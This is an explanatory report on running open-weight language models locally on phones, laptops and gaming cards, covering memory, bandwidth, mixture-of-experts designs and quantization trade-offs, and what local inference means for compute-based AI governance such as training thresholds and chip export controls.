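# Running capable AI models on consumer hardware, and what it means for compute governance

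## Training, running and governing AI models

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. Most people use such models through a company. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on servers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control, and the user's phone or laptop only sends the questions and displays the answers. Some developers, however, publish their models as files that anyone can download, and since 2023 the smaller of these have run on ordinary laptops, phones and gaming graphics cards. Once users have downloaded the file, they can run the model without going through a company or data centre. This matters to governments because much of their AI policy works through large concentrations of computing power, or "compute". Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to govern AI.

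### Weights, tokens, training and inference

The published file is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text the model produces from the text it is given. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical values that a model learns from examples during training. People usually give a model's size as its number of weights, so a 7-billion-parameter model has seven billion of them. Whoever has the file can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download it, the model is called open-weight.

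Models process and generate text in units called tokens, each often a short word or part of one. Training sets the model's weights. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed. The program computes one new token from the user's text, adds it to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete.

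Training a model is a far larger job than running it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. It lists the peak speed of the H100, a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia, as 990 trillion operations per second, and assumes that a training run achieves 30% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 would need about eleven weeks. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, therefore takes thousands of data-centre chips. The chips must constantly exchange results, so they sit together in one building with fast networking and enough power to run them all.

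Answering one person's question takes far less computation than training a model. As a rule of thumb, each new token takes about two operations per weight, or some 14 billion operations for a 7-billion-parameter model, which an ordinary laptop processor can do in a fraction of a second. The weights must also fit in the machine's memory, which rules out the largest models. Sastry and colleagues guessed that a single running copy of a frontier model might occupy a few dozen data-centre chips. Some open-weight models are also far too big for a laptop, and most people who want to run them must rent a server. An open-weight model is therefore not always suitable for local inference, which means running the model on a machine that the user owns. Local inference is possible only with models small enough for consumer hardware (phones, laptops, gaming cards and desktop machines).

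Inference still takes a lot of computing power in total. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its AI workload, because millions of people send questions all day. Serving all of them takes data centres as conspicuous as those used for training, although one person's questions can be answered without such a facility.

### Two routes for one question

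Usage monitoring is the logging and checking of what users ask a model to do. Suppose someone asks a hosted service whether two medicines are safe to take together. The question travels in encrypted form, usually attached to an account, from the user's laptop to the provider's servers, where automatic filters may check it. The model then runs on chips that the provider owns or rents from a cloud company, and the answer travels back. The internet company carrying the traffic can see that the user contacted the provider, but not what the user wrote. The provider can see the whole exchange, store it, and search it for signs of misuse. It can also close the account and hand over records when a court orders it to.

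If the same person asks a model on the laptop itself, the weights are already stored there, most likely downloaded from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A program loads them into memory and the laptop computes the answer, without needing an internet connection. Hugging Face may have a record of the download, but neither it nor the model's developer receives the question.

NTIA points out that developers who release a model's weights can no longer control or see what users do with them, and cannot take the weights back. Removing a model from Hugging Face does little once people have copies to share. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users' computers exchange pieces of a file directly, so no single party can shut down the distribution.

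Running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, though. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of the programs that people use to run models at home, traces how this software handles a question. It finds that confidentiality depends on how long the program keeps the text in memory, what it writes to disk, and how well it separates the applications connected to it. Internet scans have also found local-model servers open to the public. Another user of the machine, another program or an investigator with the hard disk may therefore be able to read the question, and a careless network setting may expose it to outsiders. But there is still no provider with usage rules monitoring for misuse as it happens.

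As a middle option, users often run larger open-weight models on rented cloud machines. The developer again sees nothing, but the cloud company has a record of the customer and knows how much computing power they use.

### Why people run models locally

Privacy is the reason people give most readily for running models locally. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where enthusiasts discuss running models at home, describes a member who worked with therapy patients and needed local inference to protect them. Organisations also have legal concerns about privacy. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on making small local models more reliable, notes that European law restricts the transfer of health data outside the EU. Running a model on a hospital's own machine avoids such a transfer.

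Cost is a weaker reason to run models locally than frontier API prices suggest. *HARISSA* puts the price of a frontier model's API, the paid interface through which other software uses a hosted model, at $50 per million output tokens, while a laptop has no per-token charge. But the frontier model is much more capable than the one on the laptop. A fairer comparison comes from a forum member in *Open AI in the Wild*, who processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 of electricity and calculated that the cheapest hosted provider would have charged $400. That hosted price is five cents per million tokens, a thousandth of the frontier price. The $380 saved would not buy a very powerful computer, and another member estimated that Apple hardware would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices.

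*Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) reports a similar result for a small startup that had been spending $325 a month on commercial AI. The startup moved roughly a third of the work, mostly routine coordination, to a local model that cost $10 to $30 a month to operate, and valued the displaced work at $88 to $117 a month. It also had to sort out its internal network, buy a backup power supply and install monitoring tools, and it kept commercial models for harder tasks. Heavy users who already own suitable hardware save money, but many others would not.

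A local model works offline, so people can use it on an aeroplane or where the connection is poor. It also makes them less dependent on a provider. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained that hosted models are opaque and unreliable, whereas a file on one's own disk stays as it is. Most of the reasons for running a model locally have nothing to do with misuse, but some members also wanted to avoid the provider's rules and supervision, and sought out "uncensored" models, which do not refuse requests.

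### How easy it has become

In early 2023, local inference was a job for specialists. Meta had released the LLaMA models, but its official code was written for Nvidia graphics cards, and a sufficiently powerful one cost at least $1,599. That March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a free program that ran the same models on an ordinary processor using ordinary memory. This was possible in large part because of quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model fits in the memory of a normal computer. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces the history of llama.cpp through 7,681 accepted code changes.

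By March 2026 llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware target, with code for chips from Nvidia, Apple, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Huawei. Few users deal with it directly. Most install Ollama or LM Studio, free applications built on llama.cpp that download and run models. Model developers also support local use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 models in February 2026 with official instructions and quantized versions for running them locally. In October 2026 the technology journalist Cale Hunt, a self-described relative novice, got a free model working on a Windows laptop in about five minutes (*As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, 2026).

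Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the company that distributes the models now also employs the people who maintain the main program for running them. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that control has moved to distributors and chip makers rather than disappeared.

### What compute governance rests on

A government that wants to influence AI could act on data, algorithms, skilled people or computing power. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that computing power is the best target because it can be detected and measured, access to it can be denied, and very few firms produce it.

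A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and fills an industrial building, so it is hard to hide. Because a chip is a physical object, its holder can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or a set of weights is easy to copy. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

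These arguments concern large quantities of data-centre chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that such chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips manufactured in 2022. A gaming card may come from the same factories, but after it is sold, nobody outside the buyer's home can tell whether it is running a game or a language model. The group advises governments to exclude consumer hardware from compute governance, largely to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary economic activity.

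Governments have built three main tools on this foundation. The first is the training-compute threshold, which attaches legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk, which brings further obligations for its developer. The European Commission can also place a model in that class on other grounds, and can change the threshold as technology changes. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked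 the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) reported to Congress.

Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, with exceptions for consumer products such as gaming chips. Under the early rules, a Chinese company could still rent abroad the chips it could not import. According to BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 is intended to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that exporters now need a licence for chips bound for a data centre that supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of processing power. That amount is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. The rule also formally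 abolished most of a January 2025 regulation that would have put some model weights under export control.

The remaining tool is to impose duties on cloud providers. Most AI developers rent their chips, so the companies renting them out can check who their customers are and report very large jobs, much as banks do with large payments. Executive Order 14110 called for these "know your customer" rules for foreign customers. A US chip export rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires buyers to screen remote users, and requires applicants to list any remote users in countries such as China, Iran and Russia.

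*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls all this "a governance of training" and finds that the EU threshold, the revoked American threshold and the emerging British code do not address inference. The description fits thresholds better than chip controls, which restrict hardware regardless of its use. Chip controls treat 700 H100s answering questions the same as 700 in a training run. All three tools are designed to leave out the single machine at home.

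### The claim that local inference is ungovernable

Some researchers conclude that compute governance covers less and less of what it was meant to control. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, argues that policy has focused on the computing power needed to build or run a system, while capabilities once limited to frontier models have spread to small models on consumer devices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the milder claim that rules based on compute offer fewer ways to control small downloadable models, though laws about the finished product may still cover some uses. Even Sastry and colleagues, who want compute governance to succeed, expect people to increasingly obtain risky capabilities with what they call "ungovernable" compute.

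The strong form of the claim is that once a capable model runs on hardware anyone can buy, no authority can govern what people do with it. Even if nobody can monitor a particular laptop, it may still be possible to influence which models end up on laptops, or what people can do with the answers. If the strong claim is true, how much it matters depends on three further questions.

- How capable are the models that run locally, and how far do they trail the frontier? A model beyond all supervision is a small worry if it can do very little.
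- How much misuse needs only inference? A fraudster may need nothing more than fluent text, while someone trying to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and skill.
- What does monitoring lose when the model sits on a private machine? The loss can be no greater than what monitoring achieves on hosted services, where people also get round it.

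## How memory and bandwidth decide what a machine can run

How capable a local model can be depends first on the machine. Memory capacity limits how large a model the machine can hold. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can read from its memory, limits how fast the model generates text. The chip's arithmetic speed matters much less when the model serves one person.

### Fitting the weights and the conversation into memory

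The space that the weights take up depends on how many there are and how many bits the file uses for each:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per weight. At that size a 27-billion-parameter model needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory, more than any gaming card has. Quantized to an average of 4.9 bits, a common choice for home use, the same model needs about 16.5 GB and fits on a 24 GB card. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, from September 2026, gives a similar figure of about 17 GB for the four-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

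The conversation also takes up memory. A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In a step called attention, a layer compares the current token with all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its "key" and "value". Recomputing these lists for every new token would be very slow, so the program keeps them in memory, in what is called the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token the user or the model adds.

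The size of the cache follows from a model's published design. Hugging Face gives the layout of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model from April 2026. Only 10 of its 40 layers use full attention, and each of those stores 512 numbers for a token's key and 512 for its value. That makes 10,240 numbers per token, or about 20 KB at 16 bits each. A conversation of 32,000 tokens takes up about 0.7 GB, and one of 260,000 tokens more than 5 GB. If all 40 layers used full attention, the cache would be four times as large. A machine that can only just hold the weights has little room for the cache, so it is limited to short conversations.

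### Why speed depends on bandwidth

A "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. To write one token, the chip must read the whole model from memory, and for the next token it must read it all again. This sets an upper limit for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Nvidia rates the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, at 936 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Dividing that by the 27-billion-parameter model's 16.5 GB gives a limit of 57 tokens per second. In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) measured about 44 on that card with a slightly larger file of 17.1 GB, which lowers the limit to 55. So the formula is a decent guide for dense models, though it overestimates speed a little.

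The same card processed a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second, 35 times faster than it generated text. Prompt processing is faster because the card can read each weight once and apply it to hundreds of tokens. Counting two operations per weight per token, the card performed about 83 trillion operations per second on the prompt and only 2.4 trillion while generating text, so most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused during a home user's conversation.

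Hosting companies use that capacity by answering many people with each read of the weights. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives speeds of about 330 tokens per second for one request and 2,660 in total for 64 simultaneous requests on an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip running a model released that week. This helps explain why home users find hosted prices hard to beat.

### Mixture-of-experts models

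A model can also run faster by reading fewer of its weights for each token. In a dense model, every layer contains a large block of weights that all tokens pass through. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller blocks there instead, called experts, and handles each token as follows:

1. The attention part of the layer runs as usual, with all its weights.
2. A small component called the router calculates a score for each expert, based on the token being processed.
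3. The program runs only the few experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs.
4. The result goes to the next layer, which has its own router and its own experts.

The machine has to store every expert because the next token may need different ones. Memory needs depend on the total number of parameters, while speed depends mostly on the active ones. This design suits hardware with plenty of fairly slow memory, a description that fits many home computers better than gaming cards.

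Ivanov (2026), in *Does the code compile?*, ran dense and mixture-of-experts models on a desktop AI box with 128 GB of memory. The dense Qwen3.8-27B generated 31 tokens per second, and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, generated 95. But the faster model's code passed its tests in only 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 for the dense model. The two models come from different generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a larger mixture-of-experts model, generated 39 tokens per second, and its code passed 26 times.

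### Qwen4-35B-A3B on a 2020 gaming card

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December 2026. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) gives its main size as 35 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active. Each token passes through 8 of 256 experts, plus one expert shared by all tokens. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters, more than the name suggests, because the file also contains a lookup table of 20.5 billion and a component of about 2 billion that guesses upcoming tokens.

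Kellogg (2026) explains how the table works in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*. At each position, the program takes the last two tokens and the last three, for example "York City" and "New York City". A fixed formula turns each sequence into eight row numbers. The program fetches those 16 rows, which hold 128 numbers each, and the model's second layer determines how much of them to use. The rows total 4 KB per token, compared with gigabytes for the active weights. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the program can fetch the rows while the first layer is still running. The table can therefore stay in ordinary memory or even on disk.

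The table still seems to matter a good deal for the model's factual recall. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, switched off a similar table in one of its research models. According to Kellogg, factual recall scores fell by 56 to 71%, but reading comprehension scores fell by only 7 to 19%.

InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* describes a test on an RTX 3090 using llama.cpp, the day after the model's release. Without the table, the four-bit file was 23.7 GB, or about 5.4 bits per weight. At that average, 3.8 billion active parameters come to 2.6 GB per token, so the formula gives a limit of about 364 tokens per second. The measured speed averaged 127 tokens per second over three runs, about a third of the limit, whereas the dense model reached 80% of its limit.

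Part of the gap probably exists because the estimate of 2.6 GB per token is too low. People who quantize models often keep the weights that every token uses at higher precision than the experts. When InsiderLLM moved all the experts off the card, the remaining weights, the cache and other working memory took up just under 4 GB. Even if the card read all of that for every token, the limit would still be a little over 200 tokens per second.

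At 127 tokens per second, each token takes 7.9 milliseconds, and reading the weights accounts for three to five of them. The card spends the rest running the routers, doing the attention step and starting a long series of small computations. The dense model has a similar overhead of about 4.5 milliseconds, but reading its weights takes 18, so the overhead is a much smaller share of the total. Because of this overhead, cutting the active parameters further would bring smaller and smaller gains in speed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran at 173 tokens per second with the same settings, so some of the overhead must come from Qwen4's new design, or from software that had supported it for only a day.

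The RTX 3090 went on sale six years before this model came out. Restrictions on selling new chips do not affect the cards people already own.

Memory still limits the length of the conversation. Qwen4 can handle a million tokens, but InsiderLLM's longest context setting on the 24 GB card was about 32,000. PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026) gives the same maximum for a different quantized version on the 32 GB RTX 5090.

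### Using ordinary memory and disk

If a model is too big for the graphics card's memory, llama.cpp can keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. In a typical desktop, ordinary memory delivers about 50 to 90 GB/s, a small fraction of the card's own memory bandwidth, so dense models run much more slowly. If a third of the 16.5 GB model sits in ordinary memory at 60 GB/s, reading that third takes about 90 milliseconds per token, and the speed drops from 44 tokens per second to below 10.

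Mixture-of-experts models work much better with part of the model in ordinary memory. Qwen4 has 35 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. Each token uses only one in 32 of the routed experts, so these experts must hold about 32 billion parameters, of which a token uses about one billion. The other 2.8 billion active parameters are the same for every token. The experts therefore take up over 90% of the model's memory but account for only about a quarter of the data read per token. This makes it sensible to put experts in ordinary memory, where the computer's main processor can run them, and keep everything else on the card. When InsiderLLM moved all the experts off the RTX 3090, the speed fell from 127 to 42 tokens per second, but the model's use of the card's memory fell from 22.3 GB to 3.5 GB.

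Qwen4 runs this way on an RTX 3060, a cheaper card from 2021 with 12 GB of memory. InsiderLLM moved the experts of 24 of the 40 layers into ordinary memory and measured 34 tokens per second. Nvidia rates the card's memory bandwidth at 360 GB/s, so the limit would be about 140 tokens per second if the whole model fitted on the card. At the measured speed, each token takes about 30 milliseconds. Reading the experts in ordinary memory probably takes about 10 milliseconds, and reading the weights on the card another 6 to 11. That leaves 9 to 14 milliseconds of overhead, compared with 3 to 5 on the faster card. The RTX 3060 is a slower chip, and in this arrangement it must also keep exchanging results with the main processor, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

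Disk is far slower still. A good solid-state drive reads perhaps 7 GB/s, so fetching 2.6 GB of active weights from it would take over a third of a second per token. Keeping the lookup table on disk causes less delay because the program needs so little of it at a time. Reading the table from disk instead of ordinary memory slowed InsiderLLM's RTX 3090 only from 127 to 124 tokens per second, although prompt processing was 22% slower. Forcing the table onto the graphics card slowed a heavily compressed version of Qwen4 much more, from 139 tokens per second to 2. This must be a software problem, since the card's memory is the fastest in the machine.

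With the table kept on disk, *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, a group that makes quantized versions of models, lists the four-bit files at 20.5 to 24.7 GB of memory and a three-bit file at about 18 GB. The conversation needs additional memory.

Much larger models can use the same methods. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses 6 billion of its 125 billion main parameters per token (Constantin, 2026, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*). RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next*, a collection of user-reported speeds, lists the full model at 180 billion parameters, or 110 GB at about 4.9 bits per parameter. One user reported 159 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 after compressing the model to about 55 GB and keeping the experts in ordinary memory. That speed also relied on guessing tokens ahead, so offloading alone would be slower.

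### Predicting several tokens per pass

The speed formula assumes that the machine writes one token each time it reads the weights. Speculative decoding can produce more than one. A small, fast component drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a prompt. The program keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one the main model rejects. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used inference program, notes that this preserves the main model's output behaviour. If the main model accepts the first two of four drafted tokens, the user gets three tokens for one read of the weights, because the check also produces one token itself.

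In multi-token prediction, the drafting component is part of the model itself. Bartlett found that this method raised the speed of Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model, from 38 to 61–64 tokens per second on an RTX 3090. It probably also explains Ivanov's result for Qwen3.8-27B, which has multi-token prediction built in. Nvidia rates the chip in that desktop box at 273 GB/s, which limits an 18 GB model to 15 tokens per second if each pass produces one token. Ivanov measured 31, so the model must have produced more than one token per pass.

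The gains for Qwen4 vary more. *繁體中文跑 Qwen4，MTP 別照官方設 3* (chingyen, 2026) reports speed gains of 20% on Chinese prose and 48 to 65% on program code, measured on two professional cards. Code gained more because it is easier to predict. With three guesses per pass, the model advanced by about 2.8 tokens at a time on code and 1.9 on prose. Faisal cites a 22% gain on an Apple M5 computer, but on InsiderLLM's RTX 3090, multi-token prediction made Qwen4 2 to 18% slower. A likely reason is that the guessed tokens need different experts, so checking them means reading more weights than writing a single token would, whereas a dense model reads all its weights in either case.

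### What each kind of machine can run

The table below counts ten tokens per second as usable, about twice as fast as most people read. Baseten's *Local Inference*, a guide from a company that hosts models, supplies the specifications and prices for the RTX 5090 and the M3 Ultra. The phone and laptop rows give typical values, and the other rows use the makers' ratings and launch prices, which may differ from current prices.

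| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Largest model at usable speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 GB, shared with other apps | about 77 GB/s | about $1,000 | 1–2 billion parameters comfortably, perhaps 4 billion |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | about 100 GB/s | about $1,000 | about 8 billion, dense |
| MacBook Pro, M5 | 32 GB, shared | 153 GB/s | about $2,000 | 35 billion, mixture-of-experts |
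| PC with RTX 3060 | 12 GB, plus 32 GB ordinary | 360 GB/s | $329 (card) | Qwen4-35B-A3B, 34 tokens/s |
| PC with RTX 3090 | 24 GB, plus ordinary | 936 GB/s | $1,499 (card) | Qwen4-35B-A3B, 127 tokens/s; 27 billion dense, 44 |
| PC with RTX 5090 | 32 GB, plus ordinary | 1,792 GB/s | $5,000 (whole PC) | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 159 tokens/s |
| Desktop AI box (Nvidia GB10) | 128 GB, shared | 273 GB/s | $3,999 | gpt-oss-120b, 39 tokens/s; DeepSeek V4 Flash cut to 91 GB, 20 |
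| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB, shared | 819 GB/s | $10,000 | several hundred billion, mixture-of-experts |

"Shared" memory serves both the main processor and the graphics processor, so a model can use most of it. Apple's computers and the AI boxes can therefore hold models that no single gaming card can, but they read the models from memory more slowly. The M3 Ultra entry is calculated from the formulas. RigBase lists a measured speed of 187 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with multi-token prediction, on a newer Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory.

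Phones can run only much smaller models. Baseten reports that even expensive phones struggle with more than one or two billion parameters, and memory, heat and battery life all limit them. By the formulas, a phone could run a model of about four billion parameters at 4.9 bits each, which would take up 2.5 GB and generate at most 31 tokens per second.

The largest open-weight models fit on almost none of these machines. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 750 billion parameters and needs about 460 GB at 4.9 bits. Only the $10,000 Mac could hold it, with little room to spare. Even at two bits it would need nearly 190 GB, too much for the AI box. らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 MoEで高速推論* (2026), a Japanese news page, also lists the newly released MiniMax M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters. At two bits it would need 685 GB, more than any machine in the table has.

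## Quantization: storing weights in fewer bits

Most of the models in the table above fit on their machines only after quantization, which replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. Anyone with the original file can do it, and the simpler methods need no training.

### Rounding a block of weights

Weights vary a lot in size from one part of a model to another, so quantization programs work on small blocks and fit the allowed values to each. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, sets out the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses, with a typical block of 32 weights. In the simplest four-bit version, the program does the following:

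1. It divides the weights into blocks.
2. It chooses a scale for each block, which is the gap between neighbouring allowed values. A simple choice is the largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign, divided by 7.
3. It divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number from −8 to 7. Four bits can represent exactly these 16 numbers.
4. It stores the whole numbers, plus one scale per block.
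5. When the model runs, it multiplies each whole number by the scale to get back an approximate weight.

Suppose a block contains the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.04. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.1.

| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
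| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |

The rounding error here is at most 0.05, half the scale. But a single large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole block. If the first weight were 2.10, the scale would be 0.3, and both 0.12 and −0.04 would round to zero. Small blocks limit this loss of precision to a few weights, but they require more scales.

"Four-bit" storage takes more than four bits per weight because each block of weights also needs a scale. A block of 32 weights uses 32 × 4 = 128 bits for the integers and 16 for the scale, for a total of 144 bits, or 4.5 per weight. Blocks of 16 would take 5 bits per weight. The newer "K" formats in llama.cpp save space by quantizing the scales too, within larger blocks of 256 weights. They can also keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The K format commonly used at home, Q4_K_M, takes about 4.9 bits per weight.

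### Reducing the damage

A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the results, so rounding errors can cancel each other out or accumulate. The better methods are designed to keep the layer's output close to the original, even if some individual weights end up less accurate.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022) introduced a method that rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. Suppose two weights, 0.33 and 0.34, usually receive the same input, and the scale is 0.1. Plain rounding turns both into 0.3, so their sum falls from 0.67 to 0.60. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, adds the missing 0.03 to the second, and rounds that 0.37 to 0.4. The sum is now 0.70, so the error is 0.03 instead of 0.07. GPTQ measures which inputs tend to occur together by running sample text through the model. The method compressed 175-billion-parameter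 models to three or four bits per weight in about four hours on one data-centre chip.

AWQ, from 2023, also uses sample text, but to find which weights multiply large inputs, since those weights matter most. It scales them up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor. For example, when rounding to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.12 would normally become 0.1, an error of 0.02. If the weight is first multiplied by four, it becomes 0.48 and rounds to 0.5. Dividing the input by four then makes the effective weight 0.125, which reduces the error to 0.005.

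Quantization can also use different numbers of bits for different layers. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.5* guide, its four-bit files keep important layers at 8 or 16 bits.

Developers can also prepare a model for rounding while they train it, which is called quantization-aware training. The training software rounds the weights each time it runs the model, but applies its small adjustments to an unrounded copy. Over time the weights reach values that still work after rounding. Google released four-bit versions of its Gemma 3 models made this way in 2025. Unsloth measured the 12-billion-parameter version at 67.07% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 67.15% for the 16-bit model. The 27-billion-parameter version lost more, scoring 70.6% compared with 71.5%.

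Ternary models go furthest, storing each weight as −1, 0 or 1 times the scale, which takes about 1.58 bits per weight. With a scale of 0.5, the four weights in the example would become 0.50, −0.50, 0 and 0. Rounding an existing model this coarsely causes large errors, so developers normally train a ternary model to work with these values. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model trained this way from the start.

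All of these techniques predate 2025. People who run models through llama.cpp now mostly use the K formats or files with a custom mix of precisions. Unsloth's latest method, from November 2026, sets each layer's precision without retraining, using sample text from coding tasks and conversations in several languages. GPTQ and AWQ remain common in programs that run models entirely on a graphics card.

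### How much accuracy each bit width costs

Kurt compared 13 llama.cpp formats on Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model, using five benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. The table shows some of the results, with file sizes and average bits calculated from the published size reductions.

| Format | Average bits per weight | File size | Average score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
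| 16-bit original | 16 | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 | 6.6 GB | 69.2 | 78.2 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 5.7 GB | 69.4 | 78.5 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 4.9 GB | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 4.0 GB | 68.1 | 73.2 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 |

Down to 4.9 bits, the differences are too small to distinguish from noise. The smallest three-bit file loses four points on average and more than nine on GSM8K. Losses accelerate as bits are removed because each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between allowed values. A symmetric four-bit grid has 15 steps between the smallest and largest value in a block, a three-bit grid has 7 and a two-bit grid has 3, so the steps at two bits are five times as wide as at four.

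These benchmarks mostly use short prompts, and quantization hurts performance more on long ones. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on tasks that included finding facts hidden in texts of 64,000 tokens or more. Eight-bit versions lost less than one percentage point on average. Four-bit versions lost between 1.8 and 6.9 points, depending on the method, and up to 23 at 128,000 tokens. The worst method, the default four-bit option in Hugging Face's software, lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score on a multilingual search task by 59 points but slightly raised Qwen2.5 72B's.

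Accuracy also fell more in languages other than English. With that same method, retrieval accuracy fell by 14 points in other widely used languages, whereas no four-bit method lowered it by more than 4.6 points in English. A more recent test of llama.cpp files, localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, found a similar pattern. It measured how far quantization shifted the model's predictions for the next token. Even at eight bits, the shift was about seven times as large on long documents, and about three times as large on text in non-Latin scripts, as on science questions. A shift in predictions doesn't always produce a wrong answer, so this test is better at showing where accuracy is most at risk than how much accuracy a user loses.

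Fewer bits do not always mean lower scores. *OWL* (2025), a study of how well models recall books in different languages, found that eight-bit quantization lowered Llama 3.1 70B's scores by up to 25 points on some translated passages, while the four-bit version often matched the original. How well a model is converted can apparently matter more than how many bits it uses.

For code, *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) found that four-bit models wrote working programs about as often as the originals on simpler tasks. On complex Python tasks, one of the methods, QuIP#, made both models tested significantly worse. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that four- and eight-bit models kept most of their accuracy when allowed several attempts at a problem. Quantization mainly made the models less reliable on a single attempt, while switching to a model with fewer weights could leave some problems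 unsolved even after repeated attempts.

### Qwen4-35B-A3B from one to eight bits

Unsloth publishes Qwen4-35B-A3B in the sizes below, which exclude the lookup table. That leaves about 37 billion weights, including those in the component that predicts upcoming tokens. Dividing each size in bits by that number gives the actual bits per weight.

| Label | Memory for weights | Average bits per weight |
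|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 40.5 GB | 8.8 |
| 6-bit | 29.2–30.5 GB | 6.3–6.6 |
| 5-bit | 25.9–27.8 GB | 5.6–6.0 |
| 4-bit | 20.5–24.7 GB | 4.4–5.3 |
| 3-bit | 17.2–19.4 GB | 3.7–4.2 |
| 2-bit | 11.9–16.1 GB | 2.6–3.5 |
| 1-bit | 9.8–10.8 GB | 2.1–2.3 |

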